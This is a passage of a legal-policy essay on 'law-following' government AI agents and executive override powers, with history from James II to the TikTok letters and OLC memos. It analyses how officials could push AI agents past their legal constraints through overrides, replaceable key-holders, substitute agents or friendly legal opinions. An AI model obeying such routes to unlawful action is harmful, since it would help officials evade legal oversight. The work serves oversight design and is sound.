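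A list of core crimes also leaves much unlawful conduct uncovered. Withholding money that Congress ordered an agency to spend is unlawful but not normally a crime. The list might or might not cover choosing political opponents for tax audits. Federal law makes it a crime for a president to ask the tax authority to audit a particular taxpayer, but a drafter thinking of assassinations might omit that offence. An exclusion for domestic targets would protect the taxpayer but not an American journalist working abroad. A legislature that chose this design would in effect be deciding which laws the executive may break with its AI agents.

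### Recording and disclosing each use

An override could instead cover every kind of act but require a record that others will see. An official would have to enter the forbidden act and sign for it, which would take away a comfort that delegation usually provides. In experiments by Köbis and his co-authors, people cheated far more when they could set a goal for a machine and leave the cheating unspoken.

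How much the record deters Palmer depends on who sees it and when. If she has 30 days to report to Congress, Stephens will be dead before anyone reads the report, and the election may be over. She might also expect immunity from prosecution, leaving impeachment and public anger as the main dangers to her. Requiring disclosure in advance would work better against a secret killing, since exposure would probably end the plan.

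In their 2026 essay, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could automatically report wrongdoing to Congress or update designated committees in real time, and whether AI systems could audit other government systems without revealing sensitive information. Such channels would make disclosure much harder to evade, provided the override did not apply to them. If Palmer could order the agents to commit the killing and falsify the log, the duty to disclose would fail when it was most needed.

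O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could set aside regulatory directives issued by AI henchmen. Congress could extend this to everything an agent does under a recorded override. A vindictive tax assessment or a cancelled benefit would then have no legal effect, so an official would gain little by ordering it. The rule would not help Stephens, because a court cannot reverse a death.

A disclosed override is a weaker check than refusal, but it still restrains officials who care about exposure. It works best against abuses that courts can reverse and that happen slowly enough for somebody to object.

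### The stop power

A stop power lets an executive halt an agent but not make it act. Palmer could have used one to call off the attack on the bus, but not to start it. An agent that is switched off does not act, just as if it had refused an order, so law-following AI does not require an agent to resist shutdown. A government can keep the ability to halt a malfunctioning or hijacked system without gaining a way to break the law through it. The argument against overrides does not apply to a stop power, which does not satisfy the argument's second premise.

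A power only to stop law-following agents can still do harm. Stopping an agent that pays benefits may be unlawful if a statute requires the payments. A president could also switch off the agents that answer congressional subpoenas or report violations, while leaving the others running. And a president who may replace a stopped agent with one that will obey illegal orders can still have those orders carried out. To prevent this, the law must also forbid the government to run a replacement that has not passed the same test as the original. O’Keefe and colleagues suggest enforcing such a rule through hardware, with Congress requiring the government to run AI agents only on chips that do not support uncertified ones.

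The US executive already has something close to a stop power over commercial models. *The Captured Exception*, an essay critical of government by individual order, describes a letter the secretary of commerce sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026, three days after the company released two very capable models. The letter required an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, including the company's own foreign engineers in California. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide that night. The essay adds that Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual statutory grounds for challenging an agency in court.

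The letter did not make either model do anything unlawful. But a company that can lose its main product in an evening has a strong reason to please the official who signs such letters, and that official might ask it to loosen a model's legal constraints. The power to stop a supplier's product can therefore be used to bargain for an override. A statute could reduce this danger by making it illegal to supply the government with an agent that has failed the law-following test, so that the company could not lawfully agree to such a request.

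### Officials below the key-holder

Most abuse of power happens far below the president. In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's sight-saving medicine.

Suppose an AI agent runs the prison pharmacy and only the state's governor can override its legal constraint. The warden tells the agent to enter a forged doctor's note that would stop a prisoner's medicine. The agent refuses, because withholding prescribed treatment in this way violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The warden would then have to ask the governor to approve blinding the prisoner over a rude remark. The governor has nothing to gain from this and would probably dismiss the warden, so the prisoner would get his medicine. In the article's second version of the story, an AI agent replaces the warden. A law-following agent in that position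 would not forge the note.

If only the leader of the executive holds the override, law-following AI still restrains nearly everyone else in government. This arrangement may even strengthen the leader's control over subordinates who break the law for their own reasons, which is a benefit if the leader is honest. The protection disappears if the leader can delegate the override, as when a governor passes it to prison wardens, so a statute would have to forbid delegation.

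The override power would also need a limit on how much one use can cover. A governor cannot personally instruct every guard, but a single override might release every AI agent in every prison from following the law. Rozenshtein recalls from his time as a Justice Department lawyer that millions of federal employees were practically ungovernable from the centre, and he expects AI to carry a president's preferences into decisions at every level. An override for a whole class of agents would carry a president's unlawful preferences just as far. An override for a single named act would at least make the president decide again each time.

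### Key-holders whom a president can replace

A legislature might require another person, a key-holder, to consent before the president can use an override. The value of this check depends heavily on whether the president can replace a key-holder who refuses.

Suppose each candidate for the post would refuse an unlawful request with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. If the president can dismiss whoever refuses and try again, the chance that at least one of *n* candidates consents is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That chance rises from 0.2 with one candidate to about 0.49 with three, 0.67 with five and 0.89 with ten, so a president who can try enough people will probably find one who consents, even though each is likely to refuse.

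Adding a second key-holder barely helps if the president can replace both. Suppose each person asked consents with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others. If the president can try ten candidates for each post, the probability of finding someone who consents for both is about 0.80. Two key-holders whom the president cannot replace are a far stronger check, because the probability that both consent is 0.04.

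| Consent needed | Chance that the president obtains it |
|---|---|
| One replaceable key-holder, up to ten candidates | 0.89 |
| Two replaceable key-holders, up to ten candidates each | 0.80 |
| One key-holder whom the president cannot replace | 0.20 |
| One of each kind, deciding independently | 0.18 |
| Two irreplaceable key-holders, deciding independently | 0.04 |
| Two irreplaceable key-holders who always agree | 0.20 |

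The last row shows why independence matters. If the two key-holders belong to the same party, rely on the same intelligence briefing and always reach the same answer, the second adds no protection. The chance that both consent is 0.04 + 0.16*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their decisions. A correlation of one half gives 0.12, three times the 0.04 for independent key-holders. Two AI agents built on the same model would make a particularly poor pair because their decisions would be highly correlated.

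Correlation has the opposite effect when a president needs only one person to consent. If all ten candidates would refuse the same outrageous order for the same reason, asking ten gives the president no better chance than asking one. But presidents do not choose candidates at random. If screening for loyalty lowers each candidate's chance of refusing from 0.8 to 0.5, and the candidates decide independently, the chance that at least one of three consents is 0.875.

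Dismissals also carry political risk, as Nixon learned from the Saturday Night Massacre. Suppose every refusal carries a 30% chance that the scandal makes the president give up. The chance of consent within ten candidates then falls from 0.89 to about 0.45. Publicity thus makes even a replaceable key-holder more useful. Secrecy removes this benefit, because Palmer would risk very little with each attempt if she could dismiss a defense secretary without anyone learning why.

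### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

For most of a century, Congress could try to create key-holders whom a president could not freely dismiss. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let presidents remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause, such as neglect of duty. Congress gave similar protection to the heads of dozens of agencies.

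On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision. Trump had dismissed a commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming any such cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), six justices held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that the president must therefore be able to dismiss at will the officers who exercise it. The Court said an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, for example by making binding rules or bringing lawsuits.

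An official who decides when the government's AI agents may act outside their legal constraints would very probably exercise executive power too. If so, Congress cannot give the override to a commissioner protected from removal, and the 0.89 figure is a better guide than 0.20. The ruling therefore supports the premise that a president who does not hold the override can replace the person who does.

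The majority defended removal as a matter of democratic accountability. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes the opinion as saying that officials can "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if the president can remove them. This is a serious reason to let an elected president control policy, but a weaker reason to let one control the key to an override, which matters mainly when the president wants something that the people's representatives have made illegal.

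The Court left some exceptions. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts gave the ordinary federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples of offices without executive power. The same day, the Court ruled in *Trump v. Cook* on the attempted dismissal of Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook. The Congressional Research Service describes the decision as upholding the governors' protection from dismissal because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition." Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) calls it a narrow ruling that the administration had not given Cook a chance to argue her case, and Texas Standard reports that she keeps her post while the litigation continues. Under either account, a new office for AI overrides could hardly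 claim the Federal Reserve's history.

The Court also did not settle whether Congress may still protect inferior officers, who work under someone the president appoints. A career inspector who holds a key might therefore keep some protection from dismissal. But a president who cannot dismiss the inspector directly could still replace the department head with someone willing to dismiss the inspector.

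Congress has other tools, which the Congressional Research Service lists for agencies in general. It can require Senate confirmation of each board member, set a quorum, or require a supermajority vote. These rules would suit an override board better than an ordinary agency, because an agency without enough members cannot do its work, whereas an override board without enough members leaves the legal constraint in force. If the law required four votes out of five, Palmer could dismiss every member who refused to approve an override, but she would then have to wait for the Senate to confirm successors, and a hostile Senate could leave the seats empty. A friendly Senate would offer much less protection, because its members would probably agree with the president.

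### Waivers the executive already holds

The executive has written exceptions into its own controls on AI in two sets of rules. The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces use them. The deputy secretary of defense may waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need, but may not waive the separate review of whether the weapon is legal.

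The directive thus lets a senior political appointee waive a procedure, but the waiver does not cover the legal question. That is better than an open override, but the department's own lawyers answer the legal question, and the department can rewrite the directive. Congress has required the department to report changes within 30 days, which gives lawmakers notice but no veto.

Civilian agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, provide human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these practices for a particular system after finding in writing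 that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

This waiver has the features of a disclosed override, with a named official, a written reason and a public record. But the official who grants it works for the agency that wants it, and the report goes to another part of the executive. The rules are also easy to replace. The memorandum replaced one that the previous administration had issued a year earlier.

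Neither document lets anyone order an AI system to break the law. Both let officials waive reviews, tests and safeguards, but the law that applies to the system's conduct stays the same. This distinction would matter less if the government adopted law-following AI through rules of this kind, because the requirement that an agent prove it follows the law would become one more pre-deployment test. An official who could waive that test could put an AI henchman to work without invoking an override. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's proposal that Congress attach the requirement to agencies' funding avoids this problem, but only if the statute omits the waiver clause.

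## How kings and presidents have claimed power to set laws aside

Leaving a waiver clause out of a statute constrains the executive only if the executive cannot set the statute aside on its own authority. English kings claimed the power to set statutes aside until Parliament ended the claim in 1689. The US Constitution mentions no such power, but some presidents have acted in ways that critics compare to it.

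### Suspending and dispensing

Kings set statutes aside either by suspending them, which stopped them from operating for everybody, or by dispensing with them, which left them in force but excused a named person. A king usually dispensed with a statute through a grant containing the Latin words *non obstante* ("notwithstanding"), which meant the grant took effect despite the statute.

Many dispensations were harmless. One licence let a merchant bring wine from Gascony in a foreign ship, although a statute reserved the trade for English ships. Parliament met irregularly and could not quickly amend a law that worked badly, so a power to make exceptions was useful.

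Lawyers did recognise limits. The king could excuse conduct that was wrong only because a statute prohibited it (*malum prohibitum*), but he could not license conduct that was wrong in itself (*malum in se*), such as murder. He also could not take away a benefit that a statute gave to one of his subjects.

### Sir Edward Hales's commission

James II, a Catholic, became king in 1685 and wanted Catholic officers in his army. But the Test Act of 1673 required anyone who held public office to take certain oaths and sign a declaration rejecting Catholic doctrine, and it let any member of the public sue an offender for £500. James gave a commission to Sir Edward Hales, a convert to Catholicism, and exempted him from the Act. Hales's coachman, Arthur Godden, then sued for the £500. Hales and Godden almost certainly arranged the suit to obtain a ruling in the king's favour.

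In early 1686, James first dismissed at least four of the twelve common-law judges because they would not support the dispensing power. According to tradition, one of them, Sir Thomas Jones, told James that he might find twelve judges of his opinion, but hardly twelve lawyers. James needed judges who would uphold the power, and because he could replace those who refused, he did so until he had enough support.

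*The Case of Sir Edward Hales, Baronet*, printed in 1689, reports the arguments in *Godden v Hales*. The king's grant let Hales hold his post "as though the Statute had never been made." Godden's lawyer accepted that the king could dispense with some penal laws, but argued that every subject had an interest in this one. The king's solicitor replied that the Act protected the government rather than anyone's property, and that the king was the best judge of what the government's safety required. He argued that a law made to preserve the state might destroy it if circumstances changed and nobody could set the law aside.

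Chief Justice Edward Herbert agreed with the king's solicitor. He reasoned that whoever makes a law may dispense with it, as God did when he told Abraham to sacrifice Isaac, and that somebody must be able to make exceptions because no lawmaker can foresee every case. Eleven of the twelve judges ruled for Hales. They held that the king could dispense with penal laws when necessary, that he alone decided when it was necessary, and that nobody could take this power from him.

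Herbert was right that lawmakers cannot foresee everything, which is also a good reason to want some way of correcting a law-following agent today. But this shows only that somebody needs a power to make exceptions. Herbert gave that power to the king because he treated the laws of England as the king's laws, although the Lords and Commons had to consent to them. If Parliament is the lawmaker, then by his reasoning the power belongs to Parliament.

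The judges also relied on a supposed precedent about sheriffs. An old statute limited how long a sheriff could serve and voided in advance any *non obstante* clause to the contrary. Herbert said the king could dispense even with that statute. On this view, Parliament could not protect a law by forbidding exceptions to it, because the king's power came from the crown itself. A modern statute providing that "no official may override this constraint" would be equally useless against an executive that successfully claimed a constitutional power to override it.

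### The Declaration of Indulgence and the seven bishops

In April 1687 James went further with a Declaration of Indulgence that suspended the penal laws on religion for everyone. By modern standards the policy was better than the laws, since it let Catholics and Protestant dissenters worship freely. But James had in practice repealed much of a religious settlement without asking Parliament. Herbert later protested that his judgment covered only dispensations to particular persons and did not support the Declaration.

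James reissued the Declaration in 1688 and ordered the clergy to read it aloud in church. The archbishop of Canterbury and six other bishops petitioned him to excuse them, saying Parliament had often declared the power to set laws aside illegal. Most of the clergy refused to read it. James had the seven bishops prosecuted for seditious libel, meaning a publication that stirred up hostility to the government.

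At the trial in June, the four judges split evenly over whether the petition was a libel. Sir John Powell, who had hesitated over Hales's case before joining the majority, told the jury that if they allowed the king's claim, "there will need no Parliament." The jury acquitted the bishops, and James dismissed Powell and the other judge who had favoured them. On the day of the acquittal, seven English leaders invited the king's Protestant son-in-law, William of Orange, to intervene with an army. By the end of the year James had fled to France.

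James had the judges' support for dispensing and had already declared the laws suspended, but he still needed thousands of clergymen to read the declaration from the pulpit. Their refusal led to a public trial over his constitutional claim, and he lost.

### The rule of 1689

Parliament settled the question in the *Bill of Rights*, which received royal assent on 16 December 1689. It treats the two powers differently.

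- Suspending laws, or their execution, by royal authority is illegal without Parliament's consent.
- Dispensing with laws by royal authority is illegal "as it hath beene assumed and exercised of late".
- For the future, a dispensation by *non obstante* is void unless the statute concerned allows one.

With the words "of late", Parliament condemned what James had done without declaring every old dispensation void. Many property rights and trading privileges rested on earlier grants, and the House of Lords did not want to upset them. The last rule, in section II of the *Bill of Rights*, closed the gap this left.

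The 1689 rule forbids an executive from giving itself a power to set laws aside but lets a legislature grant one. Parliament could still consent to a suspension, and it could write a dispensing power into any statute that needed one.

The exception for dispensations is narrow, however, because the statute being set aside must itself permit the dispensation. Parliament would decide law by law where flexibility was worth the risk. A single clause letting a president release AI agents from every law would be much broader. Parliament could pass a clause that broad, since no Parliament can bind a later one, but it would be abandoning the law-by-law approach of 1689.

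The Bill of Rights also requires "all Officers and Ministers whatsoever" to serve the crown according to these rules, so the duty falls on the people who carry out orders as well as on the monarch who gives them. The Act of Settlement of 1701 strengthened this arrangement by ending the monarch's power to dismiss judges at will, as James had done before Hales's case.

### The president's duty to execute the laws

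The framers of the US Constitution knew this history. At the convention of 1787, Pierce Butler proposed letting the national executive suspend legislation for a limited time, and every state delegation present voted against the proposal. Under the Take Care Clause of the finished Constitution, the president "shall take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed".

In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court had to decide whether this duty also gave the president some control over whether officials obeyed a statute. Congress had ordered the postmaster general, Amos Kendall, to credit a firm of mail contractors with whatever sum a Treasury lawyer found the Post Office owed it. Kendall thought the award too high and credited about $39,000 less. His lawyers argued that he answered only to the president and that no court could order him to pay.

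The Court ordered Kendall to pay. Congress had given him a duty that left him no discretion, and the president could not release him from it. The Court found nothing in the Constitution to support a dispensing power. It added that the president's duty to see the laws executed could not imply a power to forbid their execution.

*Kendall* would give a law-following agent a clear ground for refusing an order to withhold a payment that Congress had fixed by law. It would help less where a statute gives an official discretion, as most do. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president may also more easily dismiss an officer who insists on making such a payment. *Kendall* still matters after the dismissal, because the successor has the same legal duty.

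### Lincoln and habeas corpus

The Constitution does allow the government to suspend one important protection, habeas corpus, which is the right to have a court review a detention. The government may suspend it only when public safety requires this "in Cases of Rebellion or Invasion". The clause does not specify who decides, and it appears in Article I, which deals mainly with Congress.

In April 1861, two weeks after the Civil War began, President Abraham Lincoln authorised his commanding general to suspend habeas corpus along the railway route between Philadelphia and Washington. Congress was not in session, and rioters in Baltimore had attacked troops on their way to defend the capital. In May soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland militia officer suspected of helping to burn railway bridges, and held him at Fort McHenry.

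Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the fort's commander, General George Cadwalader, to produce Merryman in court. Cadwalader declined, citing the president's authorization. Taney sent a marshal to arrest Cadwalader for contempt, but the guards would not let the marshal in. Taney then ruled in *Ex parte Merryman* that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus. He could not enforce the decision, so he sent a copy to Lincoln.

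Lincoln replied to the substance in a July message to Congress. He asked whether "all the laws, but one" should go unexecuted and the government collapse to keep that one from being broken. But he did not concede that he had broken it. He argued that the Constitution let the president act when a rebellion broke out while Congress was away, and he left Congress to decide whether to legislate.

In March 1863, Congress passed the Habeas Corpus Suspension Act, which authorised the president to suspend habeas corpus throughout the country for the rest of the rebellion whenever he judged that public safety required it. The Act required the government to give federal judges lists of political prisoners in areas where the courts were working, and it provided for the release of those whom a grand jury did not indict. Under the Act, officers whom prisoners sued over their arrests could use a presidential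 order as a defence.

The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether Lincoln could act alone, although most scholars agree with Taney about who holds the power. The 1863 Act shows how the 1689 method can work in a war. Congress gave the president a very wide power but limited how long it lasted and required information that judges could use. Congress took nearly two years to pass the Act, and such delay is the weak point of relying on legislatures in an emergency.

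Cadwalader's situation also shows how an AI agent instructed to follow the law could still not know which order to obey. He had a presidential order and a judicial order that contradicted each other, and he could cite a respectable legal argument for obeying either.

### The TikTok letters

Presidents since Lincoln have more often weakened laws by declining to enforce them. The government cannot prosecute every offence, so it has to choose which ones to pursue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, though it left open whether they can when an agency abandons its statutory duties altogether. Barack Obama used this discretion widely, for example to shield from deportation many immigrants who had come to the country as children.

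Donald Trump's treatment of TikTok, a video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, went further. In 2024 Congress banned US companies from distributing or hosting the app after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance gave up control of it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. Companies that broke the law risked civil fines of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the fines could in theory have reached around $850 billion.

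On 20 January Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, but Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their app stores. The department wrote to them on 30 January, and both companies wrote back. Bondi (2025), the new attorney general, replied on 11 February in *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, telling each company that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims over its conduct during the 75 days. Two days later both companies restored the app, according to press reports quoted in MuckRock's *Attorney General Letters Implementing Executive Order 14166*.

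After Trump extended the period, the Justice Department sent another round of letters on 5 April. It told Apple and Google that they had "committed no violation of the Act" and could continue to serve TikTok without violating it. This assurance ran until 19 June, so it covered future conduct. The department also promised to intervene in lawsuits to protect the attorney general's exclusive authority to enforce the Act. It argued that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional duties over national security and foreign affairs, and that the Act was "properly read" not to infringe on them.

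The public saw none of these letters until July 2025, when lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act forced the department to release them. They covered ten companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

Jack Goldsmith, a former senior Justice Department lawyer, called the letters a claim of dispensing power in Executive Functions' *An Authority to License Illegal Conduct*. The title comes from the legal scholar Zachary Price's definition of that power. The legal scholar Vladeck explains in *165. TikTok and the Dispensing Power* that under ordinary non-enforcement, an offender whom a prosecutor declines to charge remains liable and a later prosecutor may act, but Bondi claimed to remove the liability itself. Savage points out in *Trump Claims Sweeping Power to Nullify Laws, Letters on TikTok Ban Show* that Obama's officials, by contrast, said they could revoke the protection from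 deportation they had granted and did not claim that it made anyone's presence lawful.

Trump's order resembled James II's suspensions, since it covered everyone, and the letters resembled his dispensations, since each excused a named company. The 2024 law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days if the president certified real progress towards a sale, which is the kind of exception the 1689 rule permits. KIOS's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026) reports that Trump instead granted five extensions.

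### How defenders answer

The administration's main answer is that Congress cannot use a statute to obstruct powers the Constitution gives the president. This is sometimes true. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that would have made the State Department contradict the president's policy on the status of Jerusalem, because only the president may decide which foreign governments and borders to recognise. Wake Up To Politics' *How can Trump choose not to ban TikTok* notes that Bondi's reasoning is very similar.

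Rozenshtein (2025) replies in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* that the ruling was narrow. Congress has its own power to regulate foreign commerce, and the TikTok law told companies, not the president, what to do. A "proper reading" cannot add a foreign-policy exception to a text that already sets out one specific exception. If any effect on foreign affairs were enough, a president could also set aside sanctions, trade laws and immigration laws.

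Other defenders appeal to past practice. HeraldNet's column *Trump ignores Congress’ TikTok ban; Congress shrugs* cites Thomas Jefferson, who stopped prosecutions under the Sedition Act because he considered it unconstitutional, and Obama, who stopped some marijuana prosecutions. The columnist doubts that Bondi's letters go much further, and argues that Trump can act this way because his predecessors got away with so much. This is a fair account of how the practice grew, but it does not show that any of these presidents could make a future violation lawful. Jefferson, at least, objected to a law that the Supreme Court had never upheld.

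Bondi also relied on the attorney general's authority to settle the government's legal claims. Settlements can bind later administrations, but they normally resolve past disputes and require something from each side. These companies appear to have given nothing in return for permission to continue. Rozenshtein thinks a future administration would probably not be bound. The companies would have a better defence in having relied on the government's assurance. Courts sometimes accept the argument that punishing someone for such reliance is unfair.

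No court has ruled on these arguments. In March 2026 two investors in TikTok's competitors sued, and a former ByteDance employee later joined them. The government replied that they had sued too late and had no standing, meaning they had not suffered the kind of injury that entitles a person to sue. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* (2026), the appeals court in July left that dispute to the judges who will hear the whole case, which is ongoing. By July TikTok's US business had passed to a joint venture in which ByteDance kept 19.9%.

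The Test Act let anyone sue for the £500, which made a challenge much easier, although the king's side exploited this in Hales's case. By contrast, only the attorney general could enforce the TikTok law. If Congress wants courts to review an override of government AI, it should specify in the statute who may sue.

### Removing a penalty and removing a refusal

An override resembles a dispensation because it lets the executive escape a law without persuading the legislature to change it. But a dispensation removed a legal penalty from someone who was willing to act, while an override leaves the law as it was and makes an unwilling agent act.

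| Power | Is the act still unlawful? | Can the person or agent still refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid suspension or dispensation | No | Yes |
| Decision not to prosecute | Yes | Yes |
| Override of a law-following AI agent | Yes | No |

This difference helps the executive in court. A president who used an override could say that she had not dispensed with any law, and neither the wording of the 1689 rule nor the ruling in *Kendall* would directly refute her. The Take Care Clause would still apply to her, though, and her position would be worse than Trump's in one way, because the government itself would be breaking the law, whereas the TikTok letters excused companies for breaking one.

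This difference makes an override more dangerous in practice. Hales could have declined his commission, and Apple and Google could have kept TikTok out of their stores despite the letters. James could punish the bishops for refusing to read his declaration, but he could not make them read it. With an override, he could have made the clergy read whatever he ordered. Even the judges who approved Hales's dispensation agreed that no king could license a murder, but an override with no excluded crimes would let President Palmer have one carried out.

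The same difference makes a law-following agent harder to persuade with promises than a company is. Apple and Google restored TikTok once the department had promised not to seek fines. That promise, like the promise of a pardon, should not have persuaded a law-following agent running their app stores. The department also said that serving TikTok did not violate the law. The agent would find this statement harder to dismiss, because the government's chief lawyer made it and presented it as an interpretation of the law. If an agent must accept such statements as correct, the executive can make it obey without an override.

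## Who decides what the law means for a government's AI

President Palmer could ask for a favourable legal opinion before she claimed an override. Her lawyers might write that a candidate who secretly works for a foreign enemy is a lawful military target, and that only the president can decide who fits that description. An agent that treated the opinion as settled law would pass on her order to kill Stephens. The killing would still be murder, because lawyers cannot amend the criminal code and their opinion would not authorize it. But there would be no log of an override, and every official involved could claim to have followed legal advice.

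### Opinions that bind the executive branch

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small office in the Justice Department, usually has the last word within the US executive branch on what the law means. The Judiciary Act of 1789 gave the attorney general the job of advising the president and the departments on the law, and attorneys general have delegated most of it to OLC. OLC's memo on its working methods, *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions*, describes the office's core function as giving "controlling advice" to executive officials. Under the memo, OLC lawyers must be candid and independent even when policymakers will dislike the answer.

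Jack Goldsmith, who led OLC in 2003 and 2004, explains the source of this authority in *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, a February 2025 essay in Executive Functions. The president has to see that the laws are carried out, so he has to interpret them, and his interpretation binds everyone who works under him. He normally delegates this task to the attorney general, who delegates it to OLC, and more than 20,000 executive branch lawyers follow the resulting opinions. A president may overrule them all, though presidents very rarely have. Goldsmith adds that courts cannot review most of what the executive does, so these internal opinions are often the only legal check before the government acts.

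Section 7 of Executive Order 14215, which President Trump signed on 18 February 2025, makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties" (*Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, Federal Register, 2025). Employees may not present a different interpretation as the position of the United States without the president's permission or the attorney general's written permission.

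Goldsmith accepts that this rule fits the traditional theory, but he objects to what the administration did alongside it. It gave the top legal posts to Trump's former personal lawyers, dismissed the senior lawyers of the army, navy and air force, and appeared to bypass OLC, whose past opinions contradicted some of Trump's plans. Earlier administrations accepted that the law would sometimes stop a president from doing what he wanted, and Goldsmith thinks this one does not. But Russell Vought, the budget director, had complained that lawyers in Trump's first term kept telling him plans were illegal. An elected president does have a grievance if cautious lawyers block lawful policies.

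The order does not mention AI. It takes its definition of "employees" from a civil service statute that covers individuals the government appoints, so an AI agent is not an employee under it. That gap offers little protection, because the order binds the people who write an agent's instructions, and they could hardly tell the agent to follow a reading of the law that the president had rejected.

No president has time to give an opinion on every tax file or asylum claim, but AI could also remove this practical limit on the president's interpretive power. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Goldsmith, Alan Rozenshtein imagines an "oracle", an AI system trained on the president's speeches, posts and feedback, which officials would have to consult before acting. An article in Lawfare describes his version of the idea, "TrumpGPT", as a virtual generator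 of presidential opinions. If its answers counted as the president's opinions under section 7, the president could have a controlling answer ready for every official in the government. Goldsmith doubts that the government could build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein concedes that a complete version might not be possible by then, but thinks a model for scoring asylum applications would already be easy to build.

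### The interrogation memos

In March 2002, American and Pakistani officers captured Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA believed to be a senior leader of al-Qaeda. The agency wanted to waterboard him, which meant pouring water over a cloth on his face so that he would feel he was drowning. Federal law makes it a crime for an official to torture a prisoner outside the United States. The statute defines torture as an act specifically intended to cause severe physical or mental pain or suffering, and the CIA asked OLC whether its methods would meet that definition.

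OLC answered on 1 August in two memos that its head, Jay Bybee, signed and his deputy, John Yoo, largely wrote. The first interpreted the crime of torture so narrowly that it covered very little. The memo argued that physical pain was severe only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. Yoo took this test from statutes on health benefits, where similar words help to define a medical emergency. The memo also argued that the torture statute would be unconstitutional if it interfered with interrogations the president had ordered as commander in chief. The second memo applied this reasoning to Abu Zubaydah and approved ten methods, including waterboarding. CIA interrogators waterboarded him at least 83 times that month.

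An AI agent at the CIA that deferred to the Office of Legal Counsel would have had no ground to refuse to help the interrogators, so nobody would have needed to override it. Under the office's controlling interpretation of the law, the interrogators were not committing torture.

Goldsmith took over OLC in October 2003 and found the reasoning badly flawed. In December he told the Defense Department to stop relying on a similar memo that Yoo had written for it. The first August memo leaked to the press in June 2004, soon after photographs of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib became public. Goldsmith withdrew it that month and announced his resignation. His successor, Daniel Levin, replaced it in December with an opinion that dropped the organ-failure test. But the office wrote in a footnote that it did not think its earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would have been different under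 the new standard.

In May 2005 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) again approved waterboarding. The same month it adopted its first public guide to good practice, *Best Practices for OLC Opinions* (2005). In January 2009 President Obama stopped officials from relying on the interrogation opinions, and his attorney general promised not to prosecute interrogators who had followed them in good faith.

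A Republican appointee withdrew a Republican administration's memo, which defenders of internal review can cite in its favor. But the withdrawal took nearly two years, and the replacement memo left the approved methods in place. The promise not to prosecute also shows how an opinion can protect people after the fact, even if its reasoning was wrong.

### The surveillance programme

The Justice Department and the president disagreed over a second secret programme from the same years. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required the government to get an order from a special court before eavesdropping on people in the United States for intelligence purposes. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept international calls and emails without such an order if it suspected one party of links to terrorism. The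 NSA also collected records of phone calls and internet traffic in bulk. Bush renewed the programme about every 45 days, and each time the attorney general signed a certification that it was lawful.

Yoo, at first the only OLC lawyer who knew about the programme, wrote an opinion supporting it a month after it began. The White House refused to let the NSA's chief lawyer read the opinion. When Goldsmith and a colleague reviewed it more than two years later, they concluded that Yoo had described the programme inaccurately and that one part of it had no adequate legal basis.

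The next renewal was due on 11 March 2004. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, who was exercising the attorney general's powers, refused to sign. On the evening of 10 March the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and another close Bush aide, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's bedside to ask him to sign. Ashcroft refused and told them that Comey was in charge. The next day Bush renewed the programme anyway. Gonzales signed in the attorney general's place, and the new document asserted that the president's constitutional powers overrode FISA where the two conflicted.

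The NSA continued the programme. Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and several other officials prepared to resign. Bush met Comey and Mueller on 12 March and agreed to change the programme. Later that month he stopped the bulk collection of internet records, which resumed after a FISA court judge approved a new version in July.

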